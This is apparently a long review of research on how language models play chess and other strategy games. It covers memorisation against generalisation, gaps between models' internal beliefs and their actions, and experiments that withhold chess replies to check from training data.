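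The main results suggest that reasoning involved more than retrieving known answers. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning played a legal move in all 500 new positions, none of which occur in the database, and lost only 70 centipawns on average. The model could still have used familiar patterns, because most pieces remain near their usual places after ten random moves.

Pleiss and colleagues also found that progress on unfamiliar positions slowed across successive GPT models. Average losses in random positions fell by 9% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and by 6% from GPT-4o to GPT-5. But they ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so the comparison leaves out much of what that model could do.

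### High scores from a narrow model

Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, used unaltered positions to ask whether a high puzzle score shows an understanding of chess. His model, KinGPT, has only 25 million parameters and learned only from positions paired with their best moves. On 300 puzzles that require mate in one, two or three moves, the version trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions found the right move 82% of the time, compared with 28% for ChessGPT, a chess-trained language model with 3 billion parameters.

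Another version of KinGPT, trained on both puzzles and games, scored 70% across 20 puzzle themes. C1-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning, scored 54% on a different sample of puzzles from the same themes. So written reasoning gave C1-4B no visible advantage over KinGPT, which is much smaller and answers immediately.

Tang removed the test positions from KinGPT's training data, so the model could not simply recall the answers. It learned patterns that carry over to new puzzles of the same kinds. Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains the strong results of chess-trained models. The experiment shows that a narrow program can score well on puzzles, so the score alone is not evidence of broader skill, but larger models with similar scores could still have it.

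The version of KinGPT trained only on engine games found the right move in 2% of the puzzle positions, but it also produced a legal move only 28% of the time. It had barely learned the rules, so its failure is weak evidence about whether practice in games helps with puzzles. Comparing it with the version trained on puzzles doesn't establish a clean split between two parts of chess skill either, because that version had 244 times as many positions and 20 times as much training.

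### Rules that carry over to new boards

The strongest evidence against pure memorisation comes from a network that Mészáros and colleagues trained on about 528 million positions, each paired with Stockfish's choice of move. Before training, they removed boards with sets of pieces that only pawn promotion can produce, such as three white queens, and then tested the network on boards of this kind.

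| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 71% |
| Puzzles with unseen sets of pieces | 99.6% | 68% |
| Game positions with too many pieces of one type | 97% | 30% |
| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90% | 2% |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because almost every puzzle has only one good move. With 1,000 puzzles in each set, the gap of three points is less than 1.5 standard errors, so unfamiliar pieces had little or no measurable effect. Agreement fell much further outside puzzles, to 56% in ordinary game positions. Some of that drop may come from differences between the positions, such as the number of good moves available.

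On the last set of boards, White has up to 15 knights and four rooks, while Black has only a king. The network made legal moves 90% of the time but seldom found Stockfish's move. Many moves may win on these boards, so requiring an exact match may be too strict, but the network's move was among Stockfish's ten best only 14% of the time. White can never be in check here, so these boards don't test the situation that caused GPT-5 so much trouble.

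In full games, too, the network transferred rules better than strategy. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third of six at standard chess but fifth at Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. On Lichess, where it played people and other programs, it had nearly equal ratings in the two games, 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on familiar openings, so shuffling the pieces weakens their play too.

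The network finished last at Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. Its input gave only the position, so it had no information that Black's aim had changed. It still won 76 of 250 games as Black, perhaps because capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess too.

This network is not a general language model, and it had far more structured chess training than a model is likely to get from ordinary text. It shows that this type of network can learn rules that apply beyond its training examples, but not whether GPT-5 or Claude learned them equally well.

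### Memory, difficulty or both

GPT-5 with moderate reasoning stayed above chance on positions outside the published record, so memorised answers alone cannot explain its play. With minimal reasoning, its legal moves fell to the level of chance on random boards, as expected if it relied strongly on familiar patterns. These results suggest that its immediate answers depend heavily on familiar patterns, while written reasoning lets it apply the rules more widely, with errors in demanding situations such as check.

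When a model cannot recall a position exactly, a low score can also mean that the position is hard, even for people who know the game well. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses 100 positions from computer-generated games that begin with six random moves by each side. When the test came out in December, no frontier model reached 40%. Five human players each tried 20 of the positions. The best two, one of them rated 2400, scored 75%, and the other three scored between 40% and 50%.

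A better experiment would change familiarity without changing difficulty. Flipping the board from top to bottom and swapping the colours, including whose turn it is, leaves the chess problem the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) takes this approach, testing models on positions that have been rotated, mirrored, recoloured or put into words, and finds that accurate models do not always give consistent evaluations. However, these tests concern evaluation, and a model that judges a position badly may still choose a good move.

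### How strong the 2026 models are

Newer models play much better than most of those in the familiarity experiments. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had each model play 32 games against engines of different strengths. On the Lichess scale, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201, GPT-5.6 Sol 2071 and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna 1822. The median grandmaster is rated 2730, so Gemini would score only about 5% of the points against one.

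Another measure was how often a model's first move avoided a mistake, defined as a loss of at least 10% in the chance of winning. In positions from ordinary human games, Gemini succeeded 89% of the time, Sol 87% and Luna 74%. In tactical puzzles, where usually only one move works, the rates were 83%, 82% and 54%. The gap between Sol and Luna was more than twice as large in the puzzles. This is consistent with a general ability that fails at a lower level of difficulty in the weaker model.

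*LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, an independent leaderboard, includes newer models. These are some of its ratings from November 2026:

| Model and reasoning setting | Rating | 95% range | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
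| Gemini 3 Flash, medium | 1866 | 1662–2069 | 27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 1587 | 1416–1758 | 23 |
| GPT-5, medium | 1085 | 688–1482 | 22 |
| Random legal moves | 400 | fixed | 2,003 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | 328 | 176–480 | 20 |
| GPT-5, minimal | 201 | 112–289 | 214 |

The ranges are wide, so the order of the top models is uncertain. The two sources give similar ratings for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their ratings for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by almost 500 points. Differences in opponents, prompts or the handling of illegal moves may explain this gap, so a rating measures how a model plays in a particular test.

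The effect of reasoning is much larger than that disagreement. Gemini 3 Flash rated about 1,500 points higher at its medium reasoning setting than at its minimal one. With minimal reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 both rated below a player that chose legal moves at random, probably because they lost games by making illegal moves.

Chess play without reasoning has not improved steadily with newer models either. The leaderboard's best model in this mode is GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from 2023, at 1643, while GPT-5 without reasoning is at 220. This ability seems to depend heavily on how developers trained each model.

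Pleiss and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash's play declined steeply on unfamiliar positions, but they tested it only at its minimal reasoning setting, where it could barely play a full game. No one appears to have repeated their experiment with the strongest models of late 2026 at high reasoning settings.

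## Skills that models have but do not use in play

A model may make a poor move because it lacks the skill to find a better one, or because it has the skill but doesn't use it. GPT-5 may have had chess skill that it didn't use, since it played far better when it had more time to reason. To tell the two causes apart, researchers divide a decision into steps and look for the step where the model fails.

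A player observes the position and what has happened so far. It then forms a belief about anything hidden, such as an opponent's habits, chooses the best move given that belief, and makes that move. Suppose an opponent plays rock in most rounds of rock-paper-scissors. A player who never notices this has failed to form a belief. One who notices but doesn't know that paper beats rock cannot choose well. One who works out that paper is best but plays scissors has the whole skill and did not use it.

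### Beliefs inside the model

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for the failing step in three models whose internal workings are open to inspection: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played three games:

- In a repeated matrix game, two players choose A or B at the same time, and a table gives their points. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the model has to estimate from earlier rounds.
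- In an enlarged version of Kuhn poker, three players each hold one hidden card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds.
- In The Chameleon, four players see a list of 16 words. Three of them know which word is the secret one, and the fourth, the chameleon, tries to blend in. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is.

The prompts asked for a move with no reasoning first.

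Inside a model, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe is a formula that estimates a fact from this list. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

estimate = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the numbers in the hidden state. The researchers fitted the weights and the constant b on games where they knew the right answer, then tested the formula on other games. They used the hidden state at the end of the prompt, just before the model chose its move, and they call the estimate the model's internal belief. Separately, they asked the model to state its belief, for example about how often the opponent plays A.

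The internal belief was more accurate than the stated one in four of five tests: the opponent's probabilities in a matrix game, the equilibrium of a matrix game, an opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. The exception was the secret word, where the researchers compared the hidden state with the model's own representation of each word instead of training a probe.

The comparison favours the probe because, in the matrix games, it learned from 2,600 games labelled with the right answers, while the model got a single question and no practice. The hidden states probably contain more information than the models' answers show, but how much more is hard to judge.

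Internal beliefs were also less accurate when the model had to combine several facts. In one test, the prompt stated how often each of two types of opponent plays A. Probes for the larger models identified the right type more than 75% of the time. When each type also behaved differently in "red" and "blue" rounds, accuracy fell below 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

In long games, Llama's internal beliefs also changed by about the right amount in early rounds but by too little later. In one prompt, one type plays A 28% of the time and the other 63%, so each A should multiply the odds in favour of the second type by 0.63 / 0.28 = 2.25, however many rounds have passed. A running average also changes less with each new round, so Llama may have been tracking how often each action occurred without properly weighing the two types.

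### A good belief and a poor choice

Even an accurate belief helps only if the player acts on it. One of the paper's printed games gives the model these points:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Model plays A | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| Model plays B | 8.5 | 4.2 |

Suppose the model believes that the opponent will play A with a probability of 70%. The expected payoffs are:

A: 0.7 × 3.7 + 0.3 × 9.1 = 5.32

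B: 0.7 × 8.5 + 0.3 × 4.2 = 7.21

The model should therefore play B. The belief doesn't need to be precise, because B is better whenever the opponent plays A more than about 50.5% of the time.

Sobotka and colleagues had a program do this calculation with each model's internal belief. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice scores 100, Llama's own play scored 34. Choices based on its internal belief would have achieved 96.2% of the remaining gain, for a score of about 97.5. They call this difference the belief-action gap.

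For all three models, the program's choice had a higher payoff than the model's own play in about 95% of games. This figure measures how often the program did better, not by how much. The comparison used the model's probabilities for both actions, so a model that gave the better action a 99% probability would still count as losing something. The conclusion also held when the researchers looked only at each model's most likely action, and Llama's score of 34 shows that its losses were large.

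Llama's low score also suggests a more basic problem than failing to use beliefs. The payoffs are random, so in about half of the games one action is better whatever the opponent does. In another printed example, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 and A earns 4.2 or 4.4. A player could score at least 50 without any belief about the opponent by taking the better action in all such games and flipping a coin in the rest, but Llama scored lower.

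A preference for the letter A explains part of the loss. Llama often gave A a probability above 90% when A was the better action according to its internal belief, but when B was better, B's probability was much lower and varied widely. When the researchers listed the actions in the opposite order, Llama still favored the letter A rather than the first option. Kingston and colleagues found a similar preference for labels in their small card games. Such a preference can hide a skill because the model's answer depends partly on the right action's label.

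Writing the internal belief into the prompt changed the models' choices considerably and reduced the preference for A, but it did not consistently raise their payoffs. If the models had only lacked access to their own beliefs, stating those beliefs should have raised payoffs consistently. The models may instead have been unable to weigh the belief against the payoffs in a single step.

### Whether the model can use the belief

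One objection is that a probe may find information that the model cannot use. A hidden state has to contain the earlier moves in some form, so the probe might count them even if the model never computes an estimate.

To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of formula directly on the payoffs and past moves, without the model. It did no better than chance at finding the equilibrium or the opponent's type, while the probe did well above chance, so the model must have done some of the computation for those two facts. But the formula was almost as good as the probe at estimating how often the opponent plays A. The belief-action gap depends on that estimate, so the control does not rule out the objection there.

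The researchers give two replies. First, every later part of the model starts by applying a similar linear operation to the hidden state, so anything a linear probe can find is also available to the model. Second, the gap also appears when the program uses the model's stated belief, which requires no probe. The second reply is more convincing, because a model that can state roughly how often the opponent plays A has plainly formed the belief.

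Neither reply shows that the model can multiply the belief by the payoffs, because the program did that step. The model may be unable to do it without writing anything down. The experiment therefore shows only that models have beliefs they do not fully use, not that they have the whole skill.

The researchers pushed the model's internal belief towards a chosen value by adding the probe's weights to the hidden state. In the matrix games, this moved the model's choices in the expected direction about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The internal belief seems to influence the move, but only weakly.

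When the prompt described the two types of opponent only by their payoffs, probes identified the type least well, yet Llama chose a best response 94% of the time. However, the opponent in that test played an equilibrium strategy. In the game above, that means playing A about 50.5% of the time, which gives the model's two actions the same expected payoff. If the researchers counted either action as correct in such games, the 94% is weak evidence that Llama can play well without a belief that probes can read.

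### Newer models and written reasoning

Sobotka and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They could not inspect the hidden states of these commercial models, so they compared only stated beliefs and moves.

GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering, stated much more accurate beliefs in almost every test, and their preference for one letter mostly disappeared. They also identified opponents better when there were red and blue rounds, while the models that answered immediately got worse. Sonnet's written reasoning included estimates of the opponent's strategy, which may have helped it choose. Both models still reacted too little to new evidence in later rounds, although their reactions weakened more slowly.

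The researchers report the payoff comparison only for GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without reasoning. Acting on its stated belief would have given it a higher payoff in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three. The first figure is far below the 95% for the older models, though the 95% is based on internal beliefs, not stated ones. The gap between belief and action has probably narrowed, but it was wider in the three-action games, which are only slightly larger. It is still unclear how much of the gap remains in models that reason first.

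### Knowing a method without following it

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied models that had already written out a correct method. They tested the models on bandit tasks, in which a player has 50 presses to divide among several buttons. Each button gives a random reward around its own average, which the player doesn't know. There is no opponent, but each press affects what the player knows later, so the task tests whether a model will give up a likely reward now to learn something useful.

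A standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound) gives each button a score:

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

Here *t* is the total number of presses and *n* is the number of times the player has pressed that button. The second term is a bonus for buttons the player knows little about. It is infinite for a button the player has never pressed, so the method tries every button before it repeats one.

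The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, a model from 2024, to write down the method, calculate the scores and then press a button. They measured "knowing" by checking whether the model's working gave the highest score to the button that really had it. They measured "doing" by classing each press as "best" if it went to the highest-scoring button, "greedy" if it went to the highest-scoring button among those already tried when an untried one scored higher, and "other" if it was neither.

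Gemma's reasoning was correct 87% of the time. The paper reports that in those cases, 58% of its presses were greedy and 21% were the best available. The researchers call this the knowing-doing gap. The paper's introduction gives the greedy share as 64%, so the exact rate is uncertain, but greedy presses were clearly the most common.

By this definition, a greedy press is possible only while at least one button is untried. Once the player has pressed them all, the highest-scoring tried button is also the best one. Most of the gap therefore comes from situations where Gemma should have tried an untried button. When the researchers made it press every button once at the start, its results came close to those of UCB. Gemma had only part of the skill, because it could use evidence about the buttons but often failed to collect it.

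The paper's example also raises doubts about how much Gemma knew. The model had pressed only the blue and green buttons. It correctly gave the others an infinite score, with the note "We'll explore these later", but then concluded that green had the highest score and based its press on that conclusion. It calculated the right scores but compared them incorrectly, so it didn't ignore a right answer that it had worked out.

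Gemma 2 27B is much weaker than current models, so these rates are mainly of historical interest. The closest recent figures are for GPT-5.4 mini in the matrix games, which are a different task. The definitions are still useful because researchers can use them to score the method and the action separately.

### What reward training changed

Schmied and colleagues then used reward training on the two smaller Gemma 2 models (2 billion and 9 billion parameters). The models wrote out their reasoning, pressed a button and received that button's reward, or a penalty if they named no valid button.

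Both models earned more after training. The share of the ten buttons that the smaller model tried also rose by about 12 percentage points, and it became less likely to copy whichever button appeared most often in its history. When that button had been repeated no more than ten times, the model copied it in 35% of presses, down from 70%. The habit remained strong after long runs of repetition.

When the researchers added one point to the reward for each new button the model tried, it went on to try about 70% of the buttons, compared with 50% after ordinary reward training. This supports the view that the ordinary reward alone was too weak a signal to teach the model to try new buttons. Training on examples from UCB worked better still, and brought the small model's results close to UCB's.

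The same small model improved at tic-tac-toe. A win counted as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The model's average score against a random player rose from 0.15 to 0.75. Against a strong search program, it rose from −0.95 to 0, the score of a player who always draws. But when the prompt did not list the legal moves, the average against the random player reached only 0.45, so some of the model's weakness was in reading the board rather than in strategy.

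The paper concludes that reward training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but its evidence is indirect. The researchers measured the gap in the 27-billion-parameter model, then trained the two smaller models and did not measure the gap again. The smaller models could have improved by learning a better method, by following a method they already had, or both.

### A winning method in some languages

Nim is a cleaner test because it has an exact winning method. Players take turns removing one or more objects from a single pile, and whoever takes the last object wins. A player wins by writing the pile sizes in binary and always leaving the opponent with an even number of 1s in every column. Piles of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101 in binary. The middle column has a single 1, so the only winning move is to reduce the pile of 3 to 1.

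Besides the drop in mentions of this method in Arabic and Hebrew, *Skill Issue* reports how often each model made the right first move, from a starting position with only one:

| Language | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen 3 4B | Ministral 3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.9% | 80.8% | 34.6% |
| French | 99.2% | 24.6% | 31.3% |
| Arabic | 99.4% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| Hebrew | 99.3% | 4.0% | 10.8% |

Qwen's results in English show that it can find the winning move, so its failures on the same position in Hebrew are good evidence that it has the skill but does not use it.

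Qwen's French results point to a different failure. The method appeared slightly more often in Qwen's French output than in its English output, with about 160,000 mentions against 150,000, but Qwen made the right first move less than a third as often in French. It could recall the method in French but usually failed to carry it out. Gemma did not have this problem in any of the eight languages, so even a small model can apply the same skill across languages.

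In another test, the researchers changed only the language in which a model reasoned. German was Gemma's weakest language for tic-tac-toe. When Gemma both read the game and reasoned in German, its losses exceeded its wins by 22% of games. When it read the game in German but reasoned in English, its wins exceeded its losses by 20% of games, close to the 25% it achieved using English throughout. Changing the language gave Gemma no new information about the game, so it must already have had most of the skill it failed to show when reasoning in German.

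The same change closed about 60% of the gap in SimpleTak, another board game. In Kuhn poker, the weakest and strongest languages differed by only five percentage points, so there was little to recover. All three models in the study are small, and larger ones may depend less on language.

### Chess terms and written lessons

Using correct strategic terms is much weaker evidence that a model has a skill. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) had models solve 200 chess endgame puzzles and explain their moves. She then checked whether GPT-4.1-mini's explanations mentioned an idea typical of that type of endgame, such as a passed pawn, which no enemy pawn can stop.

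In pawn endings, GPT-4.1-mini found the right move 14.0% of the time when it named a typical idea and 11.1% when it didn't. In rook endings, it did so 9.2% of the time when it named one and 14.3% when it didn't. These differences are too small to mean much, because the rates without a typical idea imply only about 3 right moves in 27 explanations for pawn endings and 5 in 35 for rook endings.

When the model's explanation named a typical idea, its move was easier to guess but no more likely to be correct. With all explicit mentions of the move removed, another copy of GPT-4.1-mini could identify it from 55% of the pawn explanations that named a typical idea, compared with 26% of the others.

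These results do not show that the model understood the ideas and failed to use them, because the study counted words without checking whether an idea applied to the position. Many of GPT-4.1-mini's errors may also have come from misreading the board, since about half of its moves were illegal or unreadable.

Fluent chess language can lead a model to choose worse moves. Parfenova gave Qwen2.5-32B an explanation from a different puzzle and had it rank every legal move. When the explanations were short, the model ranked the right move in its top three in 26% of puzzles, down from 42% when it was given only the position. So a model's written reasoning can influence its choice even if it contains no knowledge of the position.

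Written lessons from earlier games raise a similar problem. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju et al., 2026) compared people with agents designed to improve from their own past play. Some such agents write down rules or strategies and consult them in later games. Each of the study's three games has a tempting but often poor move. In Othello, for example, beginners tend to flip as many discs as possible, which can leave them with fewer good moves later.

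One measure counts how often a player finds a better move than the tempting one, in positions where the tempting move is clearly worse than the best. People improved fairly steadily on this measure as they gained experience, while the agents' gains were often irregular and temporary. Guo and colleagues conclude that current methods have limited ability to turn experience into lasting changes in play. If a stored lesson does not change an agent's moves, the agent may not be using it, or the lesson may be wrong or too vague to apply. To find out which, a tester would have to check the lesson before looking at the moves.

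### Telling absence from non-use

A tester can narrow down the failing step by asking about each one separately. In a matrix game, this takes three questions about the same position, each in a fresh conversation so that one answer cannot help with the next:

| How often does the opponent play A? | Given that frequency, which action pays more? | Choose an action | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
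| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The model did not form the belief |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The model cannot choose from a correct belief |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The model has both parts but did not combine them |

Sobotka and colleagues asked the first and third questions but had a program answer the second. Schmied and colleagues scored the method and the action together in one response, which comes close to the full test. Lin and colleagues took a similar approach in GAMEBoT by asking questions before each move.

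The last row of the table is still ambiguous because combining two parts may itself be a skill that the model lacks. To find out, the tester can check whether good play returns with new labels, another language or more reasoning. The language experiments in *Skill Issue* do this, as do comparisons of the same model with small and large thinking budgets.

A failure to bring out a skill is harder to interpret. Telling DeepSeek-Chat to concentrate on getting its pieces home in Ludo did not make it finish a piece when it could capture instead, but another change might have worked. Each failed attempt makes it more likely that the model lacks the skill, but does not prove it.

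The same questions would work for Ludo. A tester could ask which piece can finish with the current roll, then whether finishing or capturing is better on that board, and finally which piece to move. If a builder answered the first two correctly but still moved the other piece, the tester would next renumber the pieces or let the builder reason before choosing.

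## What training data teaches about a withheld skill

Researchers cannot tell from a model's moves alone whether, as Jain and Kumar suggested, it learned half of a Ludo strategy from its training data. To test whether gaps in the data cause gaps in a skill, they have to control the data. They can train a new model on data that leaves out one kind of decision, then compare it with a model trained on the full data.

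### Leaving out the replies to check

Chess suits this kind of experiment because a program can find every position of a given type. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, left replies to check out of the training data. A player in check must end the threat to the king immediately by moving the king, capturing the attacker or blocking its path. The player to move was in check in about 7% of the positions in their data.

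Marosi and Antal trained models to predict the next move in Lichess games between players rated at least 1,500. They kept every move in the records, so the models could still use replies to check when predicting later moves, but training ignored errors in predicting a chosen share of those replies. They call this target thinning.

The results depend on these quantities:

- The retained fraction, *f*, is the share of replies to check that still count in training. A full model has *f* = 1 and learns from all of them. A withheld model has *f* = 0 and learns from none.
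- Competence is the probability that a model gives to legal replies, divided by the total it gives to legal replies and to moves that leave the king under attack. If a model gives 60% to legal replies and 20% to unsafe moves, its competence is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.
- Background loss is the model's prediction error on all the other positions. Its unit is the nat, and lower is better.

A model usually improves at everything as it trains, so a withheld model late in training could beat a full model early in training. Marosi and Antal therefore compare models at the same background loss, meaning they predict the rest of the game equally well.

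Keeping only 10% of the replies delayed the skill. In models with 9.7 million parameters, background loss had to fall by a further 0.40 nats before competence reached 0.70. Leaving out an equal share of randomly chosen moves caused no delay, so the missing replies caused it, not the smaller amount of training.

### How much the other positions help

A model that learns from a tenth of the replies has much more than a tenth of the skill, because other positions also teach something about king safety. For example, a king may never move to an attacked square, whether or not it is in check. Corpus support, written τ (tau), is what the rest of the data adds to the skill divided by what the full set of replies adds.

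The formula for the effect uses odds, which here are competence divided by one minus competence. A competence of 0.95 means odds of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. Marosi and Antal assume that a prediction mixes what the replies teach, with weight *f*, and what the rest of the games teach. At a given background loss, the odds then lie on a straight line between those of the withheld model and those of the full model:

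odds(*f*) = *f* × odds(1) + (1 − *f*) × odds(0)

Corpus support comes from the two ends of this line, through odds(0) / odds(1) = τ / (1 + τ). Dividing the first equation by odds(1) and substituting gives:

odds(*f*) / odds(1) = (*f* + τ) / (1 + τ)

The natural logarithm of this ratio, ln((*f* + τ) / (1 + τ)), is the shift in log odds that thinning causes.

Corpus support fell from about 0.15 early in training, when background loss was 2.8 nats, to about 0.0145 later, when background loss was 1.85 nats. The table applies the formula to a position where the full model's competence is 0.95.

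| Replies kept | τ | Ratio of odds | Shift in log odds | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.217 | −1.5 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.0145 | 0.113 | −2.2 | 0.68 |
| None | 0.15 | 0.130 | −2.0 | 0.71 |
| None | 0.0145 | 0.014 | −4.2 | 0.21 |

Early in training, a tenth of the replies adds little, because the other positions already contribute more. Later, competence is 0.68 with that tenth and 0.21 without it.

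Corpus support falls even though the withheld model keeps improving. Across all test positions, its odds of a legal reply rose 1.5-fold between those two points in training, while the full model's rose fivefold. A gap in the data can therefore make a model's skills more uneven as the model improves overall.

The table describes a single position. The overall score moves only 0.55 to 0.67 times as far in log odds, because the shift changes little in positions where a model is already almost sure to be right or wrong.

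Marosi and Antal tested the formula on 15 small models whose training data kept between 5% and 70% of the replies. They took τ from the withheld and full models, so they had no parameters left to fit. The typical error was 0.039 in log odds, compared with an average shift of about 1.1 for the models trained with 10% of the replies.

### What the withheld models could do

The withheld models learned one part of the skill well and another badly. Marosi and Antal took positions with at least two legal replies and checked which reply a 64-million-parameter model gave the highest probability. The withheld model ranked the human's move first in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for the full model and 30% for random choice. It was nearly as good as the full model at choosing among legal replies, although training had never corrected its predictions of them.

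But the withheld model also gave about half of its probability to moves that were illegal only because the king was in check, compared with 2% for the full model. The withheld model had learned which replies players prefer, but not that check rules out most other moves.

Reading the replies may have helped the withheld model even though it never trained on predicting them. To rule this out, Marosi and Antal trained other models only on games with no checks, about 9% of the total. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the move played first among the legal replies 65–68% of the time, compared with 68–71% for full models. Ranking moves by how common they are overall would have scored 41%.

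These models' choices also depended on the position on the board. Marosi and Antal found pairs of positions in which the same piece had the same two candidate moves, but only one was legal in each position, and a different one each time. A model whose choice didn't depend on the board would choose the same move both times and never get both right, and one that chose at random each time would get both right in 25% of pairs. The smallest model got both right in 65% of pairs and the largest in 78%, compared with 93–97% for full models, so the models had learned much of the rule from the other positions, but not all of it.

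Some of this knowledge came from closely related positions, in which the king is not in check but a careless move would expose it. When Marosi and Antal also left these positions out of training, their estimate of corpus support fell by 63%. Leaving out random groups of positions lowered the estimate by 33% or 19%, roughly in line with the size of each group.

### Training on one kind of reply

Replies to check also directly test whether models learn a skill in fragments, with little transfer between them. Knights jump over pieces, so nothing can block a knight's check, and the player must move the king or capture the knight. In some other positions, blocking is the only legal reply.

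Marosi and Antal took the smallest model trained on games without a check and gave it 3,072 more examples of one kind. The table shows how much probability it then assigned to legal moves in new positions.

| Extra training | Knight checks | Only a block is legal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Replies to knight checks | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Forced blocks | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Replies to checks of any kind | 0.86 | 0.62 |
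| Ordinary moves | 0.62 | 0.35 |

Training on knight checks greatly improved replies to knight checks but did not improve blocks. The result for blocks fell slightly, from 0.39 to 0.35, but this probably had little to do with knights, since training on the same number of ordinary moves caused the same fall. Training on blocks did not improve replies to knight checks either.

This result supports the idea that this model, at least, learns skill in separate fragments. To a chess player, both kinds of reply follow from one rule, that the king must not remain under attack. If the extra training had taught the model that general rule, it should have improved at blocking too.

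The evidence is narrow because the model has only 9.7 million parameters, each row of the table comes from a single run, and the test of blocks uses 92 positions. A larger model might transfer more between the two kinds of reply.

A test that counted every legal reply might have wrongly suggested that the model had learned to answer checks in general. In 860 positions where a block was one of several legal replies, training on knight checks raised the probability of legal moves from 0.44 to 0.58. Most of that gain probably came from king moves and captures, which the knight examples teach.

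### How much data restores the skill

The models that had not been trained to reply to check needed little data to learn how. Marosi and Antal made the replies to check count in training again and measured how much more training a model needed before it gave 60% of its probability to legal moves. They call this the acquisition cost and express it as a percentage of the data that a new model of the same size needs to reach the same level.

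From the most advanced saved version of each withheld model, the additional training amounted to between 0.10% and 0.78%, excluding 50 preparatory steps. The researchers needed those steps to rebuild the running averages that the training procedure uses to set the size of its adjustments, because the saved versions lacked them. In the data for these steps, replies to check still did not count. With the steps included, the total is 3.1% to 7.5%.

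A new 9.7-million-parameter model needed 118 million moves of training. A model of the same size that had been trained without the skill needed about 0.93 million, of which roughly 66,000 were replies to check. The preparatory steps used another 6.6 million moves. The count without the preparatory moves is the better measure of how much missing data the model needed, and the count with them is closer to the total amount of training.

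Within eight steps of training on the returned data, the probability the 64-million-parameter model gave to moves ignoring the check fell from 48% to 14%, and most of the difference went to legal king moves. Its ranking of the legal replies stayed the same. So the model mainly learned from the returned data to ignore checks less often, while its preferences among the legal replies came from the earlier training.

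#### A false rule as a control

A trained model might learn any new chess rule quickly, so quick learning alone does not show that the withheld models knew anything about escaping check. Marosi and Antal therefore created a false rule by replacing each correct reply with a different move according to a fixed scheme. New models needed the same amount of data, within 6%, to learn either rule. But the withheld models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the false rule as for the true one, so they must already have learned something specific to escaping check.

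General knowledge of chess also explains part of the reduction in the data needed. The most advanced 9.7-million-parameter model needed about 13 times as much data to learn the false rule as the true one, but that is still only about a tenth of what a new model needs.

#### Low scores and hidden progress

Acquisition cost fell sharply as a model improved at the rest of the game. In one set of tests with the 9.7-million-parameter models, it was 24% at a background loss of 2.21 nats, 11% at 2.04 nats and 0.8% at 1.83 nats.

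The model's score on the missing skill poorly predicted how much training it needed to learn that skill. Among models with scores near the bottom, the higher-scoring model of a pair needed less training only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. The performance of a model trained with the missing data, measured at the same background loss, was a better predictor and ranked 85% of the pairs correctly. Two models that do equally badly in one kind of situation may therefore need very different amounts of training to learn to handle it.

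How quickly a model learns a skill also depends on whether it had the skill before. Marosi and Antal taught some models to answer check and then removed the ability through further training. Models that had never learned it needed 5 to 20 times as much data as the models that had lost it, even when both were equally likely to make legal moves at the start. Some of the models that had lost the skill recovered most of it within 12 steps of training that included no replies to check.

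A sudden recovery without relevant data suggests that the model already had the skill, which could help to tell an unused skill from a missing one. But the method is less reliable outside chess. For subject–verb agreement in English, models that had never learned the skill needed only 0.8 to 2.7 times as much data as the others, partly because the removal had left more of the skill in place.

### Molecules, capitals and computer code

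The same experiments in other areas gave a similar overall result, but how much models learned from the remaining data varied widely. In Othello, a player with no legal move has to pass. Models trained without any such passes usually learned them within about eight training steps once the examples were restored.

Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text called a SMILES string, in which a matching digit marks the place where a ring of atoms closes. A model that had never trained on the closing digits gave the right one a probability of 0.04%. Two training steps after the digits were added back to its training data, that probability had risen to 36%. The model must have been close to learning how to close rings, even though its first score suggested no such ability.

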